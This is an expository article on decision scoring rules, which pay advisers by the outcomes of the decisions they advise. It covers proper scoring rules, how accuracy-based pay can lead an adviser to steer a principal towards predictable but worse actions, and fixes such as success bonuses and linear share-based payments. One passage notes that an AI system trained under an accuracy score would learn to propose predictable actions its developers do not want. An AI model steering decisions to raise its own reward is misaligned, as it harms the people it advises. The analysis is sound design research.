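# Decision scoring rules: paying advisers by the outcomes of the decisions they advise

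## What changes when a forecast is used to make a decision?

A decision scoring rule is a formula for paying an adviser whose forecasts help the payer decide what to do. It extends the ordinary scoring rule, which meteorologists developed from the 1950s to reward honest probability forecasts of events such as rain. The extension is difficult because the adviser forecasts the outcomes of several possible actions, but the payer sees only the outcome of the action they choose.

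*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. The company asks an expert how likely each investment is to return a profit, and the expert answers two in three for solar and two in five for wind. The company builds the solar plant and later learns whether it made money, but never learns whether wind would have. If the expert had said one in ten or three in five for wind, the company would have built the same plant and seen the same result, so it cannot use that result to judge the wind forecast. The expert's payment therefore cannot depend on what would have happened under the other choice, as *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) points out. A television network choosing between two shows for one free slot faces the same problem, in an example from *Information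 Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011).

The company is called the principal, the person or institution that makes the decision and pays for the advice, and the expert is called the adviser. Solar and wind are actions. Profit and loss are outcomes, which the principal may observe after choosing. The adviser's belief is what the adviser really thinks, and the report is what the adviser tells the principal. Decision scoring rules are studied because the two can differ. Here the belief and the report both consist of conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of the outcome if the principal were to take a given action. Each can be written as a table with a row for solar and a row for wind.

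### Paying for a single forecast

It helps to leave the decision aside at first and take an event that nobody chooses, such as rain tomorrow. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a report and the outcome that followed into a payment. Write S(p, rain) for the payment when the adviser reported probability p and it rained, and S(p, dry) for the payment when it stayed dry. An adviser who believes that the chance of rain is q, and who reports p, then expects to earn

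q × S(p, rain) + (1 − q) × S(p, dry).

This is the expected score. The basic theory assumes that the adviser cares only about this number, and so is risk-neutral and has no private interest in the weather. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the adviser's belief q, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, p = q. It is strictly proper if every dishonest report has a lower expected score. The distinction matters because a flat fee of $5 is proper, as Chen and colleagues point out, but gives the adviser no reason to be accurate.

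The best-known strictly proper rule comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters would shade their forecasts to get better scores ("hedging" or "playing the system"). Brier proposed scoring them by the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if not. The original version is a penalty, averaged over many forecasts, that runs from 0 when every forecast is certain and right to 2 when every forecast is certain and wrong. In Brier's example, ten real forecasts of rain scored 0.19. A forecaster who knew only that it would rain on three of the ten occasions, and so said 30% every time, would have scored 0.42.

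A version of the score that rises with accuracy is more convenient for payments. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses 1 − (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The main alternative is the logarithmic rule, which dates back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and pays the logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to the actual outcome. Its payments are zero or negative. A fixed fee can offset these losses only up to a limit, because an adviser who calls an event impossible scores minus infinity if it happens.

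Suppose the adviser believes that the chance of rain is 70% and wonders whether to sound surer and say 90%.

| Report | Brier payment if rain | Brier payment if dry | Expected Brier payment | Expected log payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.76 |

Under the Brier rule the bolder report brings 0.08 more if it rains and 0.32 less if it does not, and at odds of 70 to 30 that is a bad trade. The same holds for any other belief and any other lie. A little algebra turns the expected Brier payment into

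1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²,

and the report p appears only in the last term, which costs the adviser nothing when p equals q and something otherwise.

Plausible formulas can easily fail this test. Suppose the principal pays the adviser the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, so a report of a 70% chance of rain earns 0.70 if it rains and 0.30 if it does not. An adviser who believes the chance is 70% expects to earn 0.58 by saying so, but 0.70 by claiming that rain is certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss this linear rule for forecasts of continuous quantities, where it also rewards advisers for exaggerating the probability of whatever they think most likely.

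Even a good scoring formula works only if the adviser receives the score itself. Witkowski and colleagues consider two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance, with a single prize for the better score. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20% chance. By reporting more than 90% instead, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, raising the believed chance of winning to 80%.

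### Where proper rules come from

The Brier and logarithmic rules are two members of an infinite family, and there is a complete description of it. A scoring rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function, meaning a curve that never bends downwards, and strictly proper exactly when the curve has no straight stretches. For a yes-or-no event Gneiting and Raftery give the recipe as

S(p, yes) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

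S(p, no) = G(p) − pG′(p),

where G is the convex function and G′(p) its slope at p. (Where G has a corner, any line that touches it there and stays below will do for the slope.) With more outcomes the slope becomes a vector with one component per outcome, and the payment when outcome ω occurs is G(p) − G′(p)·p + G′_ω(p).

The formulas look less arbitrary on a graph with the adviser's belief on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and money on the vertical axis. Each report fixes two payments, one if the event fails and one if it happens. The report's line runs straight from the payment for failure at the left edge to the payment for success at the right edge. The line's height at any belief is the expected payment from making that report, for an adviser with that belief. An adviser with belief q picks the report whose line is highest at q.

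The upper edge of any collection of straight lines is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. This is why convexity enters, and *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) explains the connection for a much wider class of problems. Properness means that the line for report p reaches the upper edge at the point p. Proper payments can also be constructed from any convex curve, by drawing the line that just touches the curve at p and using its heights at the two edges of the graph as the payments for report p. This line is never above the curve, so no lie can beat honesty. If the curve has no straight stretch, the line touches it at only one point and every lie does strictly worse.

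The Brier rule comes from the curve G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). At p = 0.7, the curve has height 0.79 and slope 0.4, and its tangent line has height 0.51 at p = 0 and 0.91 at p = 1, as in the table. The tangent at p = 0.9 has height 0.75 at p = 0.7, which is 0.04 below the curve. That gap is the expected score an adviser loses by exaggerating a belief of 0.7 to a report of 0.9.

The proof is short, and Border calls it "surprisingly easy" in *Convexity and incentive design*, but the general result took time to establish. John McCarthy stated it without proof in 1956. Later work extended it from finite lists of outcomes to continuous quantities, and Gneiting and Raftery then extended it to general outcomes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this history.

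Any convex curve will do, so the principal can choose which errors to penalize most. A small misreport lowers the adviser's expected payment more where the curve bends more sharply. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, so reporting 54% when the adviser believes 50% loses 0.0016, the same as reporting 1% when the adviser believes 5%. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is about 0.003 for the misreport of 54% and about 0.041 for the misreport of 1%. A principal who cares about rare disasters might well prefer the logarithmic rule.

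### Predictable events pay better

The height of the curve at a given belief is also what an honest adviser with that belief expects to earn. Under the Brier rule, that is 0.75 for an event the adviser thinks is a coin flip, 0.79 at 70%, 0.91 at 90%, and 1 when the adviser is sure. The logarithmic curve is also lowest in the middle and highest at the ends. So two equally honest and competent advisers can expect quite different pay if one has an easier question. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme example, using a form of the Brier rule for many outcomes. An honest forecaster expects 1 when the outcome is certain, but only 1/m when m outcomes are equally likely. With ten outcomes, the forecaster whose outcome is certain expects ten times as much, even though that forecast requires no skill.

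Weather services have long known that forecasters score better where the weather is easier to predict. Border's example is the television weatherman in *L.A. Story*, who can forecast days ahead because the weather in Los Angeles is always perfect. To compare forecasters in different places, meteorologists use skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast (usually the historical average) as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so they are safer for ranking forecasters than for paying them.

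In the ordinary setting, the difference in pay gives forecasters no reason to lie. The Los Angeles forecaster is overpaid, but cannot earn more by lying about the weather and cannot make the weather easier to forecast. For the same reason, the principal can add a bonus that depends only on the outcome. Chen and Kash write the general quadratic rule with an arbitrary constant for each outcome, so the adviser might receive an extra $100 whenever it rains. The bonus tilts the whole curve, but it doesn't depend on the report, so the best report stays the same.

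All this assumes that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", as McCarthy wrote in 1956 (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). The assumption is reasonable for rain but false for the energy company, because the company asked for the forecasts in order to choose what to do.

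What exactly goes wrong? The chance that solar would make money, if the company built it, need not depend on anything the adviser says. (Some forecasts do alter the very thing they describe, a forecast of heavy traffic for instance, and that is a separate complication.) So there is still a fact for the adviser to be honest about. But the report now affects which row of the table the world will test. Call the principal's fixed way of turning reports into a choice the decision rule. The adviser's expected payment becomes a sum over actions, in which each term is

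(chance that the principal takes the action, given the report) × (expected payment if the principal takes it, given the belief and the report).

In the rain example, the adviser's report affected only the payment. Here it also affects which action the principal chooses. An adviser can therefore raise the expected payment either by forecasting better or by getting the principal to do something else. The higher pay for predictable events and the harmless-looking bonus for rain now matter because they can give the adviser a reason to influence that choice.

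### Three things a principal may want

How serious this is depends on what the principal needs to know, and the literature separates three aims.

The principal's most modest goal is to learn which action is best. The energy company would only need to be told "solar". A principal may also want an honest forecast for that action, here two chances in three, perhaps because the lenders will ask for it or because building nothing is still possible. Or the principal may want honest forecasts for all the actions, including the two in five for wind. The company could then see how close the choice was, and it would already have a forecast for wind if the solar site fell through.

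An adviser can satisfy one of these aims and fail another. Suppose the company follows the max decision rule, which always takes the action with the best reported forecast, and the adviser believes the original figures of two in three for solar and two in five for wind. A report of nine in ten for solar and two in five for wind leads to the right action with the wrong forecast for it. A report of two in three for solar and one in ten for wind gets both the action and its forecast right, and misleads the company only about wind, which it was not going to build. A report of one in ten for solar and two in five for wind is worse, because it leads the company to build wind, although the forecast for wind is honest. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, this last report is observationally correct, meaning correct for every action the principal might take, and counterfactually incorrect, meaning wrong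 about an action the principal will not take. Years of results from the wind farm would support the adviser's forecast even though the company had made the worse choice.

So it is not enough to check forecasts against the results of the actions taken. Chen and Kash address this with a condition called quasi-strict properness. A payment formula meets it for a given decision rule if no report has a higher expected payment than a completely honest one, and any false forecast for an action the principal might take has a strictly lower expected payment. Lies about the other actions may leave the adviser's expected payment unchanged, but they cannot raise it, even by changing the principal's choice. Under strict properness, every lie about any action must lower the expected payment. This is impossible if the principal always takes the action that looks best, because the payment then cannot depend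 on how the other actions would have turned out.

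## Why does paying for accuracy lead an adviser to steer the decision?

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, were the first to work out what happens when a principal uses a scoring rule to pay for advice on a decision. In their setting, each action has either a good or a bad outcome, and a single adviser reports the probability of a good outcome for each action. The adviser knows the principal's decision rule, which is deterministic, meaning that the same report always leads to the same action.

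No payment formula can make every lie costly to the adviser in this setting. Worse, the usual scoring rules can reward an adviser for talking the principal out of the best action.

### Why some lies cost nothing

Suppose two advisers to the energy company both think solar has a two in three chance of making money. One gives wind a two in five chance, so an honest report from that adviser is report A. The other gives wind a one in ten chance, and that adviser's honest report is report B. The company follows the max decision rule, so it builds solar after either report.

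Because the advisers agree about solar, they also agree about what each report is worth. Report A has an expected payment of

2/3 × (payment for A if solar profits) + 1/3 × (payment for A if solar loses),

and this is the same number for both advisers. The same goes for report B. A strictly proper formula would have to make A worth more than B to the first adviser, and B worth more than A to the second. That is impossible, since both advisers are comparing the same two numbers.

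The argument works for any deterministic rule. Suppose each of two actions has a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of success, so the adviser could hold any of nine beliefs. Each honest report leads the principal to take one action and includes a forecast for that action. With two actions and three possible forecasts, there are only six combinations, so at least two of the nine beliefs must share one. No payment can strictly reward the adviser for telling those beliefs apart.

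The principal cannot solve this problem by making the payment depend on the forecasts for the other actions as well, because the adviser would then report whichever of those forecasts paid best, whatever they believed. Chen and Kash show that under a proper formula the adviser's expected payment cannot depend on those forecasts. Their proof still applies to a partly random decision rule if the rule sometimes gives an action no chance of being chosen and the forecast for that action could change without altering the chances of the others.

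Othman and Sandholm therefore settled for the weaker quasi-strict properness. Chen and Kash point out that the original definition had a problem with ties. An adviser who gives both actions a 50% chance can report 40% for one of them. The principal then takes the other, about which the adviser was honest, and the adviser loses nothing. Chen and Kash's version allows this because it requires strict honesty only about actions the report might lead the principal to take.

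### Talking down the better action

The logarithmic rule is not even quasi-strictly proper. In Othman and Sandholm's example, applied here to solar and wind, solar has a 50% chance of success and wind has a 25% chance. The company pays a fixed fee of 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to the actual outcome.

If the adviser is honest, the company builds solar. The adviser gave the plant a one-half probability of making money, so the payment is 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70, whether or not it does.

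Now suppose the adviser reports 20% for solar and stays honest about wind. Wind looks better, so the company builds it, and the adviser expects

1 + 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 ≈ 0.756.

The false 20% does not enter this sum, and any figure below 25% would have worked equally well. Nobody will test the forecast, because the company won't build the solar plant. The lie gains the adviser less than 0.06 but halves the company's chance of a profit.

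The adviser would not have gained by inflating the forecast for wind. If the adviser reports 50% for solar and 51% for wind, the company builds wind and tests the false forecast, and the expected payment is about 0.694, slightly less than for an honest report. The scoring rule therefore still rewards honesty about the action that the company takes, but it cannot penalize a falsely low forecast for an action that the adviser persuades the company not to take.

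The problem also arises with scoring rules other than the logarithmic one, and with more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the Brier rule for many outcomes would lead an adviser to recommend an action that is certain to end badly over a better one with several equally likely outcomes.

### The honest payoff must rise with the chance of success

Write f(p) for the payment after a success and g(p) for the payment after a failure, when the adviser's forecast for the chosen action was p. An adviser who honestly believes in that forecast expects

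T(p) = p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p).

T(p), the adviser's expected score for honestly reporting that an action has probability p of success, is the height of the convex curve from which the scoring rule comes. Under the max decision rule, the adviser can get the principal to take any action that has some chance of success by reporting honestly on that action and giving lower figures for the rest. The adviser wants the action with the highest T(p), while the principal wants the one with the highest p. For these to be the same action whatever the adviser believes, T must rise with p over the whole range from 0 to 1.

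If T fell anywhere, some lower probability would pay more than a higher one. An adviser who held those two beliefs about two actions would then gain by making the better action look worse. T can't have a level stretch either, because strict honesty about the chosen action requires T to be strictly convex. A strictly convex curve with the same height at two points must dip between them, so it falls somewhere.

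This rules out a large class of payments at once. A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats the two outcomes alike, so that a forecast of 90% followed by success pays the same as a forecast of 10% followed by failure. In symbols, g(p) = f(1 − p). The Brier and logarithmic rules are both symmetric. For any such rule,

T(p) = p × f(p) + (1 − p) × f(1 − p),

and swapping p with 1 − p changes nothing. An action with a 10% chance of success therefore pays an honest adviser exactly as much as an action with a 90% chance. A curve like that cannot rise all the way, so no symmetric rule is quasi-strictly proper under the max decision rule.

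A strictly convex, symmetric curve is lowest at one half, so the adviser will steer towards one of the more extreme probabilities, and under the Brier rule always towards the one farthest from 50%. Chen and Kash list "probability farthest from 0.5" among the decision rules for which they can construct a payment, though they call it strange. The curve they use for it is (p − 0.5)², which is the Brier curve moved down by a constant. The Brier rule would therefore be exactly right for a principal who wanted the most predictable action and did not care whether it was predictably good or bad.

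The Brier rule therefore does no harm in some decisions. If an honest adviser gives solar two chances in three of success and wind two in five, the adviser expects a score of 0.78 if the company builds solar and only 0.76 if it builds wind. But if the adviser gave wind one chance in ten, the expected score for wind would be 0.91, and the adviser would gain by steering the company towards it. The temptation grows as the bad option gets worse. A company that knew all its options had at least an even chance of success could use the Brier rule safely, because above one half the expected score rises with the chance of success.

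The main reason to insist on symmetry, given by Hudson (2024) in *Joint Scoring Rules*, is that a symmetric rule rewards accuracy alone, so the principal need not specify preferences over all the outcomes. An asymmetric rule has to build those preferences into the payment. With two outcomes the principal only has to name the good one, but specifying preferences over many outcomes can be much harder. Hudson, who has AI advisers in mind, notes that the difficulty of specifying human values is a well-known part of the alignment problem.

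### Adding a bonus for success

Othman and Sandholm gave up symmetry. Their working rule pays 1 − (1 − p)² if the action succeeds and −p² if it fails. An honest adviser then expects

T(p) = p × [1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p) × p² = (2p² − p³) − (p² − p³) = p²,

which rises from 0 to 1 as the chance of success does. The adviser who gave solar 50% and wind 25% now expects 0.25 from honesty and only 0.0625 from talking solar down.

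The new rule differs from the ordinary Brier rule only in paying 1 less for failure. The company could create the same incentives by lowering every Brier payment by 1 and adding a bonus of 1 for success. When the adviser was forecasting rain, a bonus that depended only on the outcome didn't change the best report. Here, the bonus makes the curve slope upwards everywhere, which removes the adviser's reason to steer the decision.

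How large must the bonus be? The slope of T is

T′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p)].

The bracket is the rate at which the adviser's expected payment changes as the report moves away from an honest p. Honesty is the best report, so this rate is zero, and

T′(p) = f(p) − g(p).

The honest payoff therefore rises exactly where success pays more than failure, which is where a report's line slopes upwards on the graph of payments against beliefs. So the general condition is that success must pay more than failure for every report, except that the two payments may be equal at a report of zero.

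The plain Brier rule breaks this condition for every forecast below one half. An adviser who forecast 10% receives 0.19 if the action succeeds and 0.99 if it fails, so such an adviser would prefer the company to choose something likely to fail. For a forecast p, the payment for success minus the payment for failure is 2p − 1. Adding a bonus of 0.5 for success still leaves this difference negative for forecasts below 25%, and a bonus of 1 is the smallest that works for every forecast.

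Chen and Kash note that Othman and Sandholm's published conditions omit one that the pair's proof needs. The expected payment must also curve downwards around the honest report, so that the report is a maximum rather than a minimum. Chen and Kash's own proof gives a slightly stronger result than quasi-strict properness requires, because the adviser strictly prefers leading the principal to the best action, rather than being indifferent between that and a worse one.

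This alignment depends on the company following the max decision rule. Suppose it prefers solar for other reasons and will build wind only if wind's forecast is more than ten points higher. If an adviser believes 50% for solar and 55% for wind and reports this honestly, the company builds solar and the adviser expects a payment of 0.25. By reporting 40% for solar instead, the adviser gets wind built and expects about 0.30. Othman and Sandholm proved more generally that a deterministic decision rule can have a quasi-strictly proper payment only if it switches between actions at points where the actions' forecasts are equal.

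Their result assumes that the same payment formula applies whichever action the principal takes. Chen and Kash let the formula depend on the action too, which makes more decision rules workable. For example, the company could base payments on the curve p² for wind and (p + 0.1)² for solar. The adviser would then expect 0.36 from solar at 50% and about 0.30 from wind at 55%, and would have no reason to interfere with the company's preference. But the company has to know how strong its preference is and build that into the formula before it asks for advice.

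### Why the logarithmic rule needs more than a bonus

It might seem that a bonus of 1 for success would repair any proper scoring rule. It does not repair the logarithmic rule. Using natural logarithms, the payment is 1 + ln p after a success and ln(1 − p) after a failure. An honest adviser expects

T(p) = p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

and the slope of this curve is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)). The slope is negative whenever p is below 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27.

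| Chance that the action succeeds | Expected payment, Othman and Sandholm's rule | Expected payment, 1 for success plus natural-log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | −0.05 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | −0.15 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic payment, an adviser would rather see the principal take an action with a 1% chance of success than one with a 60% chance. The 1% action almost never earns the bonus, but its outcome is so predictable that an honest forecast reduces the adviser's payment very little. The 60% action earns the bonus more often than not, but its outcome is much harder to predict, and the bonus doesn't make up for the worse forecasting score.

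A larger bonus shrinks the dangerous range but doesn't remove it. With a bonus of 5, the curve still falls for probabilities below about 0.7%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove the general condition for removing the range in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, where they train language models with a reward of the same form as Othman and Sandholm's rule. The bonus must be at least as large as the greatest amount by which the score alone pays more for failure than for success. For the Brier score, that maximum is 1. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

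A principal who likes the logarithmic rule could limit forecasts to between 1% and 99%. Failure could then score at most ln 99, or about 4.6, more than success, so a bonus of 5 for success would be enough. But the adviser could no longer report the difference between a chance of one in a hundred and one in a million, and being able to report such differences is what makes the logarithmic rule attractive for rare disasters. For most decisions, the Brier score with a bonus seems simpler.

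### What the impossibility leaves open

Both impossibility results still stand. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) treats them as a known limit on designing payments for advice and lists several ways around it from the earlier literature, each of which changes something in Othman and Sandholm's setting. For instance, if the principal gives every action some chance of being chosen, all the forecasts could be tested, and suitably scaled payments can make honest reporting strictly best for all of them.

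Another way to keep advisers from steering the decision is to hire a second one. Hudson proposes paying each adviser their own score minus the average score of the others, so that the payments sum to zero. If the principal takes a more predictable action, everyone's score goes up together, so nobody is paid more. When the advisers disagree about an action, the principal believes the more favorable forecast.

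In the solar and wind example with the base-10 logarithmic score, two advisers might both believe 50% for solar and 25% for wind. If one reports 20% for solar and the other is honest, the principal believes the 50% and builds solar. This tests the false forecast, and the adviser who made it expects to end up about 0.10 behind the other. If both report 20%, the principal builds wind and their scores cancel out, but either could then gain about 0.10 by telling the truth about solar. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports from which no adviser could gain by deviating alone, the principal takes its preferred action and all the advisers are honest about it. The scoring rule can be symmetric and the choice deterministic. The proof makes the strong assumption that all the advisers know the true probabilities. It doesn't cover advisers who have different information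 or who can make side payments to each other.

A principal that has only one adviser and doesn't want to leave the decision partly to chance has to settle for less information. With two outcomes, Othman and Sandholm's rule reveals the best action and its true chance of success, and the principal gives up only reliable forecasts for the actions it rejects. With more outcomes, it has to give up more. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a principal that values some outcomes above others and wants the action with the highest expected value can strictly reward an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of that value, but can't also strictly reward honesty about other features of the forecast, such as how widely the results might vary, without giving the adviser a reason to recommend a more predictable action.

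## What can a principal learn if it always follows the recommendation?

The energy company could ask only which plant to build and what outcome to expect, instead of asking for a table of forecasts. The adviser recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, the principal takes that action, and the payment depends on the forecast and the actual outcome. The same payment formula applies whichever action the adviser recommends. Oesterheld and Conitzer first published their analysis of this arrangement in 2020.

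There can now be more than two outcomes. The principal has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, and wants the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. For the company, utility might be profit in millions of dollars. A payment formula is proper here if recommending the best action and forecasting its outcome honestly gives the adviser at least as high an expected payment as any other recommendation and forecast. This must hold whatever the adviser believes, because the principal has to set the formula before learning those beliefs.

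### Why a score for accuracy distorts the recommendation

Suppose solar would earn 2, 4, 6 or 8 million with equal probability, and wind would certainly lose 1 million. The company pays the adviser by the Brier rule. The payment is twice the probability the adviser gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. An honest forecast for solar earns 2 × 1/4 − 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. An honest forecast for wind earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the adviser recommends wind, the certain loss. Hudson points out that training an AI system to propose actions under such a score would teach it to propose predictable actions rather than the ones its developers want.

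With two outcomes, a bonus for success solved this problem. The natural extension is to pay the adviser 1 for every million of profit, on top of the Brier score. The adviser then expects 5.25 from solar and nothing from wind. But if the company could also build a hydroelectric plant certain to earn 4.5 million, the adviser would expect 5.5 from that and recommend it over solar, even though solar earns 5 million on average. If the company cuts the Brier part to a tenth, the adviser recommends solar again, but would still prefer a hydroelectric plant certain to earn 4.95 million. However little weight the company puts on accuracy, that weight can lead the adviser to recommend the less profitable of two options if their expected profits are close enough.

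The conflict doesn't arise when the only outcomes are success and failure, because the chance of success then determines the whole forecast, including the expected utility. Two actions with the same expected utility are therefore equally easy to predict, but with three or more outcomes, one can be easier to predict than the other.

### Only the expected utility can be strictly rewarded

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this conflict arises under every proper formula. An adviser who recommends the best action expects the same payment for an honest forecast as for almost any other forecast with the same expected utility. The principal therefore cannot strictly reward honesty about anything beyond the recommendation and its expected utility, including the chance of a loss.

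The proof begins with two actions that have the same expected utility. Under a proper formula, an honest adviser must expect the same payment for recommending either one. If one paid more, the adviser would still recommend it after it became very slightly worse than the other, because the expected payment would change only slightly.

Now take three outcomes, worth 0, 5 and 10, and two forecasts.

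| | Chance of 0 | Chance of 5 | Chance of 10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe forecast | 10% | 80% | 10% | 5 |
| Risky forecast | 45% | 10% | 45% | 5 |

The safe forecast is a weighted average of the risky forecast and an even safer one that also has an expected utility of 5. An honest report earns the same expected payment, T, under all three beliefs. When the safe forecast is true, reporting it therefore earns T, which is a weighted average of what the same report would earn in expectation if the risky forecast were true and if the even safer one were true. Neither of those amounts can exceed T, because an honest report earns T under each belief and no other report earns more. Since they average to T, both must equal T. An adviser who believes the risky forecast can therefore report the safe one without lowering their expected payment.

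Ordinary scoring rules come from a curve that gives the adviser's expected payoff for reporting each forecast honestly. When the principal always follows the recommendation, this curve is straight across all forecasts with the same expected utility, so the adviser loses nothing by replacing the true forecast with another that has the same expected utility.

The theorem has a small exception for forecasts that assign zero probability to a possible outcome. The principal could impose a huge fine whenever an outcome given zero probability occurs, since an honest adviser would never expect to pay it. This helps little because a dishonest adviser can avoid the fine by reporting a probability of one in a million instead of zero.

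Apart from similar edge cases, the principal must also pay the adviser the same amount for outcomes it values equally. If the company cares only about profit, it can't pay the adviser extra for correctly forecasting that the profit will come from subsidies rather than from high electricity prices.

### Ways around the limit

A principal that needs the full forecast could ask someone else for it after settling on an action. That forecast can no longer affect the choice, so an ordinary scoring rule works. The forecaster must be independent of the adviser who recommended the action, because an adviser who expected to be paid for the forecast as well would again have a reason to recommend an action with a predictable outcome.

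Boeken and colleagues show how a principal can get the full forecast from a single adviser if it knows that its options differ in expected utility by some minimum amount. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and the expected utilities of any two actions are more than 0.1 apart. The principal pays the adviser the utility it obtains, plus 0.1 times a strictly proper score that also lies between 0 and 1. A better forecasting score can add at most 0.1 to the payment, too little to make up for recommending a worse action. The adviser therefore recommends the best action and forecasts all its possible outcomes honestly. Boeken and colleagues suggest that it might be reasonable to assume such a gap when the choice is whether to take a bold step, such as a risky operation.

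This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the formula to work for every belief, including the belief that two actions are almost equally good. If two options are closer than the principal thought, the adviser may recommend the worse one, but the loss in expected utility can't exceed 0.1.

The limit also doesn't apply to facts that the action cannot change. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella will find out if it rained whichever they choose, and can then work out how good each choice would have been. Della Penna proposes scoring a recommendation by how good the recommended action would have been given what happened, whether or not the principal followed the advice. This method cannot help the energy company, which never learns how wind would have done.

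Oesterheld and Conitzer include one such fact in their model. The principal may have private evidence, such as a confidential survey of the site. The adviser gives a recommendation for each possible survey result and forecasts which result the company has. The company can pay for this forecast with the Brier rule because the advice cannot alter the survey.

### Why the payment must follow a straight line

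Since only the expected utility matters, the report can shrink from a whole distribution to a single number m, the expected utility that the adviser forecasts for the recommended action. Write y for the utility that the principal then obtains. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, apart from edge cases, every proper payment has the form

payment = n(m) × y − c(m),

where n(m) is never negative. For any given report, in other words, the payment rises in a straight line with the principal's utility, or stays flat. Such a function is called affine.

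To see why, compare two actions that both have an expected utility of m and differ in only one possible result. Under one action this result is worth exactly x, and under the other it is a gamble worth x on average. An honest adviser reports m for either action and, by the theorem, must expect the same payment from both. The payment for x must therefore equal the average payment over the gamble. This holds for every possible gamble only if the payment is a straight-line function of utility. The line cannot slope downwards, because the adviser would then gain by recommending an action with lower expected utility.

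Many familiar pay packages fail this test. Suppose the adviser holds a stock option that pays a fixed percentage of any profit above 5 million. The option pays nothing on a certain profit of 5 million, but an even chance of 0 or 9 million gives the adviser a half chance of being paid a percentage of 4 million. The adviser therefore recommends the gamble, although it is worth only 4.5 million on average. A cap on the payment can make the adviser too cautious. If the adviser's share stops growing at a profit of 5 million, a certain 4 million pays the adviser more on average than an even chance of 0 or 12 million, although the gamble is worth 6 million on average.

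An adviser who shares in profits but can't be made to share in losses effectively holds an option. The company can fix this with an advance fee large enough to cover the adviser's share of the worst possible loss, because adding a constant keeps the adviser's pay linear in profit.

Economists call a payment of a fixed share a linear contract. It aligns the recommendation with the principal's interest when the adviser already has the relevant knowledge, but it may not be the cheapest way to pay for work. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) gives an example with costly work in which the principal keeps 3 under the best linear contract and 3.5 under the best contract of any kind. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies advisers who must pay to acquire their information.

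### Selling shares at rising prices

The formula works as if the adviser paid a total of c(m) for n(m) shares in the principal's project, each of which pays 1 per unit of utility.

If the principal gives the adviser a fixed number of shares in the project, the adviser wants the project to go as well as possible and so recommends the best action. But the principal learns nothing about how good that action is. To find out, the principal can offer more shares at prices that rise with each purchase. The adviser keeps buying as long as the next share costs less than its expected value, so the price at which the adviser stops is the forecast. The prices must be the same whichever action the adviser recommends, so that however many shares the adviser plans to buy, it expects to profit most from recommending the best action.

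How much the principal learns depends on the prices at which it offers shares to the adviser. If the principal gives away one share and offers one more at a price of 0.5, it learns only whether the adviser thinks the expected utility is above or below 0.5. Offering shares at a continuous range of prices reveals the adviser's exact estimate.

The simplest continuous list sets the price of each tiny fraction of a share equal to the number of shares already bought. Buying m shares then costs m²/2, the area of a triangle with base and height m, and the payment is

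m × y − m²/2.

Suppose the adviser believes that the better action has an expected utility of 0.6 and the worse one 0.4.

| Reported expected utility | Expected payment if the adviser recommends the better action | Expected payment if the adviser recommends the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.035 |

Honesty about the better action earns 0.18, more than any other combination. Exaggerating to 0.7 means buying the last tenth of a share at prices between 0.6 and 0.7, when the adviser thinks a share is worth only 0.6, and this loses 0.005. In general, if the true expected utility is μ, the expected payment is

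μ²/2 − (m − μ)²/2.

The adviser maximizes the first term by choosing the best action and removes the second by reporting its expected utility honestly.

When y can only be 1 for success or 0 for failure, the formula pays m − m²/2 for success and −m²/2 for failure. These payments are half those in Othman and Sandholm's rule. Othman and Sandholm also require success to pay more than failure. Here the difference between the two payments is n(m), so the adviser must own some shares.

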